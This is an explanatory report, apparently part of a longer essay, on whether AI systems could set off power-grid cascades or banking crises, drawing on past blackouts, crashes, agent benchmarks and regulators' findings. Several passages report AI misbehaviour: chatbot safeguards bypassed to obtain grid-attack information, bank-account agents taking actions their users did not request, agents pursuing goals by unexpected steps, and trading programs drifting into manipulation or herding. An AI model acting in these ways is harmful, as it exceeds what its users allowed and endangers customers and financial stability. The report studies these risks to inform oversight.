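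Operators have to control voltage as well as frequency, and voltage differs from place to place, while frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields and delivers no net energy to customers. Too little reactive power in an area lowers the voltage, and too much raises it. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, heavily loaded ones consume it, and generators can do either. Low voltage can stall motors and high voltage can destroy equipment, so relays act on both.

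When a large generator fails, others raise their output automatically within seconds. In continental Europe, these fast reserves can cover the sudden loss of 3,000 MW. If the grid's frequency still falls to 49 cycles a second, relays begin to cut off blocks of customers. The grid may also split into islands, some of which keep their power. Most of these defenses rely on local measurements and need no central computer. A faulty AI assistant in a control room therefore can't disable them unless the utility lets it change their settings.

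### Two cascades without AI

The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada began slowly. At 2:14 p.m. on August 14, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the control room got no warning that the alarms had stopped. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its emergency limit. Without alarms, the operators didn't realize their grid could no longer withstand another loss. Power shifted to smaller lines, which failed one after another.

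Just before 4:06, another major line disconnected because heavy load and low voltage had produced readings like those of a short circuit. The failure then spread across parts of eight states and Ontario in about seven minutes, and the blackout eventually cut off more than 60,000 MW of demand. The US-Canadian task force that investigated found that cutting off about 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the spread.

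The alarm software did not control any part of the grid, but it contributed to the blackout by leaving out information while people still had time to act. An AI assistant that sorted alarms could fail in the same way, even without permission to open circuit breakers. Having a person make the decisions is little protection if that person's only information about the grid comes from the faulty software.

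The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, spread much faster. It left 60 million people without power, according to *Obsolete electricity grid triggered blackout in Portugal and Spain, experts reveal* (Pacheco, 2025). ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

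The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was the first of its kind because excessive voltage drove it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) explains that operators had damped oscillations on the grid that day with measures that also raised the voltage. At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 MW around Granada disconnected. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. By 12:33:21, every alternating-current line from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the final separation came at 12:33:23, when the direct-current lines to France also failed.

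The three initial losses add up to 2,010 MW, well below the 3,000 MW that Europe's reserves can cover. The main problem at that point was rising voltage, not a shortage of power. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused more generators to disconnect. Automatic load shedding started, but ENTSO-E found that it could not stop a cascade of this kind. Cutting off customers corrects a shortage of power, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

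The panel found no single cause. According to Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, and generators could already disconnect at 435 or 440. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Operators also used shunt reactors, devices that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 they had connected only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity and had no time to connect the rest. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain.

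None of the causes on the panel's list is an AI failure, but several were settings and limits that people had chosen long before that day. Utilities could let AI make such choices. If one AI tool chose the voltage settings for hundreds of solar plants, it might make the same mistake at every plant, and the mistake could go unnoticed until the voltage rose.

### What AI does on grids in 2026

The danger from an AI system depends partly on whether it forecasts, advises or controls. In closed-loop control, software measures the grid, acts, and measures again without waiting for a person. Conventional automation has adjusted generators this way for decades. AI on high-voltage grids still mostly advises people. No grid operator appears to have announced that it lets a language-model agent switch major lines by itself. Closed-loop AI is more common in home batteries and electric-car chargers.

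Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) write in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that language-model agents have barely entered grid work that demands verified physical calculations. Much of the research on these agents concerns tasks done away from the live grid. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that studies how a proposed new connection would affect a grid. The agent passed 49 of 56 test scenarios. *TuneBench* (Tessitore, 2026) tests whether agents can adjust a computer model of grid equipment until it behaves like the real equipment.

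Tessitore works for Terna, Italy's grid operator, and explains that operators use such models to check whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance. A mistake in this work wouldn't disconnect anything by itself, but it could make a dangerous operating limit look safe, and operators might then rely on that limit for years.

### How well agents handle simulated grids

Researchers have tested AI agents on standard simulated power networks. A network's size is given in buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) gave language models control of three simulated networks with up to 69 buses. The researchers created emergencies, including one with 29 simultaneous violations of operating limits. A planning agent could open or close switches, add batteries or reduce customers' demand. Other agents tested each plan on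 a copy of the network and reversed any plan that failed to improve it.

Four of the six models solved every case, while the two smallest solved 63 and 44 percent. The weakest model almost never reduced demand, which the researchers think may explain some of its failures. The test was easier than real operation in one important way, because the planner could add batteries wherever it chose, which no control room can do in an emergency. The researchers call the system an exploration, not a finished product.

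The fastest model took just under six seconds on average. In Spain, the lines to France and Morocco disconnected only five seconds after generation was lost in Badajoz at 12:33:16, so an agent this fast would barely have had time for one attempt. For now, language models are more likely to affect a blackout by what they do in the hours or months before it than by what they do during the cascade.

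Much of that earlier work is finding out which failures the grid couldn't survive. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) built a system at Argonne National Laboratory in which a language model plans the study and conventional software does the calculations. They asked six models for the five most critical lines on a 118-bus network. Five models gave the same list and reported that the worst overload would reach 137 percent of a line's limit. GPT-5 Mini gave a list that differed by one line and reported a worst overload of 165 percent.

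The researchers suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found a danger that the others missed, but they had no reference answer for this task. An operator would have to run the ordinary calculation for every line to find out which report was right. That is easy on a network of this size, and it would make the agent's list unnecessary.

Searching for dangerous pairs of failures is harder. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a 39-bus network with 46 lines and transformers that could fail, which makes 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs. Each agent could check only 80 pairs before reporting the 20 worst. The limit imitates a large grid, where checking every pair takes too long because 10,000 lines would make about 50 million pairs. The paper repeated the test under eight operating conditions and compared the agents with simple programs.

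| Method | Average share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
|---|---|
| Program that checks the most heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Program that combines three ways of ranking pairs | 23% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

GPT-5.5 did much better than chance but worse than a one-sentence rule, and its results varied widely between operating conditions. Command-R found 13 percent of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit a report. None of the language models tried to make the grid safer by changing generator output, although they had a tool for it. Newer models may do better. The simulation left out voltage limits, so no agent could have found a danger like the one in Spain.

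*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by some of the same researchers, does include voltage. It tested whether agents could fix a simulated solar plant with badly chosen control settings. The plant failed all eight required tests, and after a dip in voltage it stopped delivering power for about 19 seconds. The agents could change four settings and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 fixed the plant in all ten runs, usually on the first attempt, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in nine. However, the models chose different settings, and passing the same eight tests doesn't prove that those settings would work equally well in other situations.

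In the study's other task, agents had to pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and look for remedies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 succeeded in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, and Haiku 4.5 in seven. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, never finished, mainly because it could not operate the simulation software. Typical runs took 6 to 12 minutes, which is fast enough to plan for the next hour but much too slow to respond to a cascade.

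Before running the simulations, the agents had to estimate how bad each fault would be. All five models that completed the task underestimated the second-worst fault, by 15 to 36 percent. The errors were small in absolute terms, and the agents corrected them by simulating. But models from three companies had erred in the same, unsafe direction, possibly because they had all drawn on the same stored examples of past faults. If so, buying models from different companies would not protect utilities that share the same data.

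Rojas and colleagues conclude from results like these that an agent should report a number only if trusted engineering software calculated it and a separate check confirmed it. In one experiment, an agent that scheduled car charging without such software left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much demand unmet as one that used it. Following this rule doesn't guarantee success, because the agent still has to choose what to calculate and what to do next. Their agent for diagnosing grid emergencies followed the rule and reduced the total number of violations by about half, but it fully repaired only 17 of 39 cases.

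*PowerBench* (2026) found something similar when it had agents retrieve and analyze data about grid equipment. The agents did reasonably well with one device but struggled with several, and many of their failures came after they had found the evidence they needed. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) also warns that an agent's errors can build up over repeated steps. It finds that the field still lacks adequate human oversight and guarantees of safe behavior when conditions change.

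In these experiments, a conventional program could still check the basic N-1 rule for every line. A utility that kept running that program would catch many of an agent's mistakes before they caused harm.

### Many devices acting at once

A cascade could also start with customers' equipment. Suppose a million electric cars are charging at 7 kilowatts each, and the software that manages them stops and restarts them together in response to the price of power. When they restart, demand jumps by 1,000,000 × 7 kW = 7,000 MW. That is more than twice the sudden loss that continental Europe's fast reserves can cover. About 430,000 cars restarting together would be enough to reach that limit.

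A jump of that size wouldn't necessarily black out Europe. If the frequency fell far enough, relays would cut off some customers, and the rest might keep their power. Simple timers set to the same minute could cause the same jump without AI. AI could make it harder to foresee, because separate programs that each choose the cheapest moment may all choose the same one. A random delay would largely solve the problem. If the cars restarted over 30 minutes, demand would rise by about 233 MW a minute, which operators could match with ordinary reserves.

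Something like this happened on July 22, 2026, when data centers in northern Virginia suddenly disconnected from the grid and switched to their own backup generators. PJM runs that high-voltage grid, which covers all or parts of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) put the lost demand at 3,000 MW, but PJM's later account, *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026), puts it at nearly 4,000 MW. It was the largest such event in PJM's history, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026).

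Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026) reports that the data centers disconnected after a routine fault on a transmission line, even though the grid's protection had cleared the fault correctly. With so much demand gone, voltage and frequency jumped, and operators at PJM and the local utility, Dominion, had to rebalance the grid quickly. They succeeded, but the rise in voltage is worrying because high voltage made generators disconnect in Spain.

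Some of these data centers presumably run AI, but no AI system decided to disconnect them. The event raises concern about how large computing sites draw power, and examining the models that run there would not have prevented it. NERC, the grid standards body, had investigated a similar event in 2024 and has issued an industry alert about such loads. PJM wants data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances, and Patel reports that PJM submitted a proposal to federal regulators in November, separate from NERC's.

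### Deliberate attacks and the record so far

The N-1 rule is based on the assumption that failures are accidents, which seldom disable several important parts at once, but an attacker can deliberately target several. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, released by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in November 2026, GAO investigators bypassed the safeguards of widely used chatbots and obtained information that could help someone attack the electrical grid.

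Attackers have cut off power without AI. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies and left about 225,000 customers without electricity for several hours. The outage didn't cascade across the country, and crews restored power partly by operating equipment manually. An attacker who wanted a cascade would have to disable equipment that is more important to the grid, or attack when the grid had little spare capacity.

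As of early December 2026, no public investigation appears to have traced a major blackout to an AI system. This is only weak evidence that AI is safe for grids, because utilities have so far given it little direct control. An AI error could also be hard to identify afterwards. Investigators of Spain's blackout could not fully reconstruct the oscillations that preceded it because the grid had too few high-speed measuring devices, according to the trade site Digital Substation. If an AI system set a line's limit too high, the line would overheat just as it would if an engineer had made the same mistake, and only the utility's own records could show whether the AI or an engineer had set the limit.

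## Could AI systems cause a banking crisis?

A bank absorbs losses with its equity, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, much as a power grid uses spare capacity to cope with the loss of a line. An AI error at one bank would normally reduce that bank's equity without affecting other banks. To cause a banking crisis, AI would have to use up the equity of many banks at once, or make their depositors and lenders withdraw their money at the same time.

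Warnings about AI in banking often confuse three problems. A bank's systems can stop working, leaving customers unable to reach money that is still there. An automated system can lose a bank money by making mistaken trades or payments. Many firms can also react to the same news in the same way, which drives down prices or drains deposits even when every system works as designed. All three problems occurred before modern AI, so there is a record of how much damage they do and what ends them.

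### When a bank's systems stop

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to online banking. The bank did not return to normal until December, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million. But it stayed solvent and there was no run. The outages at several US banks in November 2026 were failures of the same kind.

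An outage is more dangerous if people already doubt the bank, or if it stops a payment network that other banks rely on. UK Finance (2026), a trade association, summarizes a July finding by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole British financial system. The committee found that advances in frontier AI since December 2025 have raised the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational weaknesses, and that banks may have less time to repair flaws. In August the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told the G20 countries that these risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

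### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The SEC explained how in a 2013 order.

Knight had written new code for its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the switch therefore started Power Peg. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 engineers had moved the part that kept count and had not retested Power Peg, so the server went on trading without limit.

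Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Nothing stopped the router automatically, so the losses continued until Knight's staff stopped it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody had set these up as alerts or acted on them. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, so those started Power Peg too. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million a few days later, and no other firm failed. A competitor merged with Knight in 2013.

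The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a control that stopped the orders after one minute would have prevented nearly all of it. The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, which is a simple check. An agency that examined the new code before release would probably have approved it, because the servers running it worked properly until Knight removed it. A bank could install a well-tested AI agent just as carelessly.

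An agent can also do damage even when it is installed correctly. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent may take an unexpected step to reach the goal its bank assigned, and that the resulting weaknesses can compound if it keeps working inside the bank's systems. The damage from Knight's software was obvious, but a bank might take much longer to notice damage from an agent that was succeeding at its task.

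### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint staff report on the crash that September.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then resold them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the company's program sold faster.

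A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume can cause its own sales to grow. If traders pass each contract among themselves k times within a minute, selling s contracts creates s × (1 + k) of volume, and the program sells 0.09 × s × (1 + k) in the next minute. That is more than s whenever k is above about 10. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

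By 2:45:27 the price had fallen more than 5 percent in under five minutes. A second later, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause and the price began to rise. The prices of individual shares took longer to stabilize. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below their levels moments earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later canceled these trades, and regulators introduced pauses for individual shares. Prosecutors subsequently charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash through fake orders, so its causes are still somewhat disputed.

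The selling program did what its user had told it to do. A test would have revealed the danger only if it had included the other traders' programs. A five-second pause was enough to stop the fall in prices, because the companies behind the shares were worth as much as before and buyers soon realized it. A bank run is harder to reverse, because nobody can cancel a million withdrawals as easily as an exchange can cancel an absurd trade.

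### Why a small loss can force large sales

A bank with assets of $100 billion and debt of $95 billion has equity of $5 billion, so its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 20. If prices fall 2 percent, the assets are worth $98 billion. The debt is unchanged, so equity drops to $3 billion and leverage rises to almost 33. To return to a leverage of 20, the bank can hold only 3 × 20 = $60 billion of assets, so it must sell $38 billion and use the proceeds to repay debt. In general, a bank with leverage L that loses x must sell (L − 1) × x to restore its leverage, so here each dollar of loss forces 19 dollars of sales.

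The effect on everyone else depends on how many banks sell at the same time. Suppose every $100 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.2 percent. One bank selling $38 billion would lower them by less than 0.1 percent. If ten such banks own the same assets and follow the same rule, they sell $380 billion and prices fall by another 0.76 percent. Each bank then loses about $0.46 billion on its remaining $60 billion of assets and has to sell roughly $9 billion more, which pushes prices down again. Each round of sales is smaller than the last, and an initial price fall of 2 percent ends at about 3 percent.

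In a thinner market, the banks might not survive. If $100 billion of sales lowered prices by 1 percent, the first round of sales alone would lower them by 3.8 percent. That would cut each bank's equity from 3 to about 0.7, even if every bank completed its sales before prices fell.

Real banks are less fragile than the one in the example. They own many kinds of assets, they don't have to revalue most loans every day, and they usually hold more equity than the rules require. Supervisors can also relax the rules, as the Federal Reserve did in April 2020 when it temporarily left government bonds out of one leverage requirement for large banks. Funds that borrow to buy bonds are closer to the example.

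British pension funds came close to such a spiral in September 2022. Many had borrowed to increase their exposure to government bonds. When bond prices fell after the government announced large tax cuts, the funds had to provide more collateral, so they sold bonds to raise cash and prices fell further. The Bank of England stopped the fall by buying £19.3 billion of bonds in just over two weeks. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for November describes a more recent case, in which hedge funds that were reducing their borrowing contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. The effect on other markets was limited, but the report points out that many hedge funds borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in several countries.

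None of these sales required AI. AI could make them worse if it led more firms to the same conclusion, or led them to it sooner. If five of the ten banks in the example used a different model that treated the fall as temporary, and their supervisors let them wait, the first round of sales would be half as large. Whether the banks' models give different answers can therefore matter more than how accurate each one is. In April 2025 the Financial Policy Committee raised another possibility, that a trading system could learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it.

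### How fast deposits can leave

Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, lost more than $40 billion of deposits, about a quarter of the total, on March 9, 2023. The bank expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it, and the government guaranteed all its deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost about $17 billion over ten days in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew their money much faster using only phones, group chats and online banking.

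AI agents that manage people's cash could make bank runs even faster. Suppose a bank has deposits of 95, of which it holds 15 in cash, and agents control a fifth of the deposits, or 19. If the agents withdraw all of this over ten days, the bank loses 1.9 a day and has about eight days to borrow against its loans before the cash runs out. If they withdraw it within an hour, the bank is 4 short the same morning, and the central bank has to arrange a rescue before it has worked out what is wrong.

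Deposit insurance would discourage most of these agents from joining a bank run, if their designers took it into account. The US government insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so an agent managing an ordinary household's savings would gain nothing by withdrawing them from a troubled bank. At Silicon Valley Bank, about 94 percent of deposits were above the limit. The danger is greatest at banks with many corporate customers, and companies are also likely to give agents large sums to manage.

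An AI agent that moves deposits in search of higher interest would resemble a deposit broker, a firm that places other people's money with banks. Brokered deposits have caused trouble before, and American bank regulators restrict weak banks' use of them. It is unclear whether those regulators have authority over an AI agent that does similar work for a depositor.

### What officials have found

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, have surveyed British firms' use of AI four times, most recently for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Adoption reached 86 percent, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026), up from 75 percent in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

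These figures include a great deal of harmless office software, so it is more useful to know what the firms let AI do. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the survey's results for agents:

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that a person controls | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
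| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows. People still make most trading decisions. Fewer than one firm in ten expected to let agents execute trades within the next year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. The percentages are rough because only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they reported on themselves.

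Dependence on suppliers is further along. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, also reports that outside companies provide 53 percent of the AI systems that firms rate as most important. In 2024 their share was a third, but that figure covered all AI uses, including unimportant ones. Three suppliers account for 79 percent of the relationships that firms reported for cloud services and computing power. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about security. An approving agency with full access to a model could learn things that most of these banks have never checked.

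The pattern is similar worldwide. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76 percent of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57 percent used Google's and 35 percent used Anthropic's. These shares total 168 percent, so many firms use more than one developer and have an alternative if one service stops. But models from different developers could still produce the same decision about whether to sell. The top three cloud companies served more than 80 percent of the firms, and a bank that buys models from two developers may still run both on the same cloud.

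The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 and other countries, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI. They lacked comparable data and a common definition of AI, and found it hard to judge which suppliers were critical. The board has since set out 12 practices for responsible adoption, covering areas such as testing and incident management. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported that exchange-traded funds that used AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took more than a year. The AI funds also traded more in the panic of March 2020, which the IMF saw as possible herd-like selling. However, there were few such funds, and heavy trading in a panic doesn't prove that they copied one another.

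British officials and legislators disagree about how urgent the risk is. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see approach" that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It asked for stress tests designed around AI and wanted the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under direct supervision. The Bank replied that risks were "likely to increase, potentially rapidly" as firms adopted more advanced AI. By November its Financial Policy Committee still thought that firms made limited use of AI agents in the most important financial functions, but it wanted safeguards to increase as agents gained authority. It warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each agent worked as intended.

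Neither the committee's warning nor the legislators' demands included a call for approval before release. A stress test built around AI would examine many firms together, while the procedure in *Certified Safe* would examine one model at a time.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve system, tested this in a 2025 paper subtitled "Taming the Animal Spirits". "Animal spirits" is John Maynard Keynes's phrase for the emotions that drive investors. They gave language models a game that earlier researchers had run with financial professionals.

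In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act in turn. Each sees the earlier trades and receives a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time, then chooses to buy, sell or do nothing. The price adjusts after each trade to reflect what that trade revealed. Suppose it has risen to 70. A trader with a favorable hint should put the chance of 100 at (0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or 84 percent, and buy. With an unfavorable hint, the chance is (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3), or 50 percent, and the trader should sell. In the basic game, following one's own hint is always the best choice, and someone who buys against an unfavorable hint because others have bought is herding.

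The models made the rational choice in roughly 60 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model and the version of the game, compared with about half for the professionals. The economists concluded that AI advice might reduce bubbles. They also found that the models had picked up some human biases, and that they would herd when copying others was profitable and they were instructed to maximize profit.

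This is good evidence against the idea that language models panic as people do. It is weaker evidence about correlated action, because every trader in the game had a separate hint, whereas ten banks that use the same model to read the same news in effect share one. If each hint has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that ten separate hints are all wrong is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million, but a shared hint misleads all ten banks 30 percent of the time. The banks would then all sell by mistake without copying one another. The game also had no borrowing and no depositors, so nothing could force a trader to sell.

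Other simulations let the programs trade continuously. Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance professor at the University of Florida, built an artificial stock market in 2025 in which language models played different kinds of investors. The models followed the strategies in their instructions even when this lost money, and the market sometimes produced bubbles. So the firms that write the instructions may have more influence on whether agents act alike than the models' developer does. A study from the Wharton School found that trading programs could arrive at something like price manipulation by responding to each other's trades, without communicating. The Bank of England is now running simulations with AI agents as portfolio managers. Business Quarter describes this work, Project Logos, as a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own.

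Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define emergent behavior as system behavior that nobody can deduce from the system's parts. They explore it through imagined scenarios, including one in which trading agents herd in an electricity market. The definition may be too strict for finance, because in the leverage example anyone who knew the banks' rules and holdings could have calculated the sales in advance.

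### Could AI start a run?

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada have made the best-known argument that AI systems could cause a banking crisis. Their 2024 paper on AI and financial crises relies on economic theory, so it describes a mechanism but doesn't measure its probability. They reason that AI systems are very good at quickly working out whether other investors are about to run. These systems may calm markets after small shocks by buying cheap assets, but after a large shock they may all run, and a crisis that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

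A hypothetical example shows how depositors can suddenly switch from staying to leaving. A depositor who leaves ends up with 95 after fees and lost interest. A depositor who stays ends up with 105 if the others stay and 60 if they run. If the probability that the others run is q, staying is worth 105 − 45q on average, which is less than 95 once q is above 10/45, or about 22 percent. People would estimate q differently and reach that threshold days apart. AI agents with similar models and the same news might all reach it in the same minute, and each would be right to expect the others to leave.

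The argument is weakest in assuming that the agents would act alike. Depositors have different fees, insurance and reasons for keeping an account, so their thresholds would vary even if they all used one model, though nobody yet knows by how much. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to build AI systems of their own, connect them to those of financial firms, and set up rescue lending that starts automatically when a crisis does. Automatic lending would be fast enough, but banks that can count on it may take more risks.

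AI-generated rumors could also start a bank run. In February 2025 the British research group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed 500 bank customers AI-generated posts and headlines claiming that their money was unsafe. About a third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27 percent said they were somewhat likely to. The researchers estimated that £10 of social media advertising could shift up to £1 million of deposits. That estimate is probably much too high, because people who say they would move their money often don't. Criminals could write such posts with models that are already public, or without AI.

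### Agents inside customers' accounts

On October 22, 2026, Axios reported that major US banks had detected "unauthorized" AI agents in customers' accounts, meaning agents that the banks had not vetted or approved. The Axios reporter told CBS News, for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in many cases the customer would have agreed to the access and given the agent a username and password. Most banks' rules require customers to log in themselves.

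Unnamed sources told Axios that some agents had contacted banks' call centers or seemed to take actions that their users hadn't asked for. The sources also said that banks often can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. That makes the apparently unrequested actions, the most alarming part of the report, the hardest to confirm, because the customer may have wanted an action that surprised the bank.

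Axios reported no stolen or lost money. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The report named Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks responding to the problem but did not say that each had confirmed a case.

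Banks had begun to act before the story appeared. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on October 13 that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent", as Hong (2026) reports in *You don’t want rogue agents*. The bank blocks agents it catches using customers' passwords, and its executives said customers might be liable for what such an agent did. Several other banks have restricted agents too. Most let agents see an account but not move money, or plan to. The German bank Scalable Capital lets AI assistants place trades if the customer approves each one, but they can't make payments or withdraw cash.

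These limits reduce the risk of a run by agents much more directly than testing the underlying model would, since an agent that can only read a balance can't withdraw money. They work only if the bank can recognize an agent, which is hard when the agent logs in as the customer. Meta, whose agent Muse can read customers' financial accounts, is developing a standard by which agents would identify themselves to companies. An approving agency could require developers to adopt such a standard, which may be the most useful step it could take to protect deposits. Agents built from open-weight models could still ignore the standard.

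### Documented failures and modeled ones

Outages, runaway trading programs, forced sales and very fast bank runs are all documented, but the programs in the older cases followed fixed rules, and people made the withdrawals. Criminals' use of AI agents is also documented. Hong describes a Cloud Security Alliance note on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. The theft did not threaten any bank's survival.

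No public investigation appears to have found that AI agents caused a bank to fail, set off a run or started a spiral of forced sales. The evidence on these risks is still limited to theory, simulations and one laboratory game in which the models behaved better than professionals. The absence of a case is only mildly reassuring because so few firms rely on agents this way: 2 percent of British firms give them broad autonomy, and the largest trading firms keep decisions with people. Supervisors could learn more from the share of deposits that agents can move without a person's consent and the share of those agents that run on the same model, but nobody seems to publish either figure.

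## The November 2026 outages at US banks and agencies

Between November 12 and 17, 2026, serious outages hit Microsoft's email service, the US air traffic system, JPMorgan Chase and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA). None of these organizations called its outage an attack, but officials soon linked some of them to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found. If the officials are right, those outages are the best-known case of indirect failure so far.

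### Microsoft and the air traffic network

The Microsoft outage began at 16:20 UTC on Thursday, November 12, and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Most Exchange Online users could not reach their mailboxes. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage affected 74 countries. The outage also disrupted Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, so offices that relied on it could lose both Copilot and email.

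Microsoft first blamed a technical problem during a network upgrade and said it had "no indication" that hackers or AI agents were responsible. A few days later it traced the outage to a defect that had been dormant since a July update. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, explains that the defect made certain Windows servers stop responding under heavy load. On November 12, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The servers would have coped without the defect. When some of them stopped responding, the system automatically redirected their traffic, which presumably overloaded more servers, much as power lines fail one after another.

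Microsoft doesn't appear to have said whether the July update fixed a security flaw. An indirect link to AI is therefore possible, but there is no evidence of one.

On Friday, November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all US flights for several hours, and the disruption continued over the weekend. Reported cancellations range from 12,000 (106.3 The Buzz, 2026, *Small Arkansas FAA Equipment Glitch Grounded Flights Nationwide*) to nearly 20,000 (Richardson, 2026, *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*).

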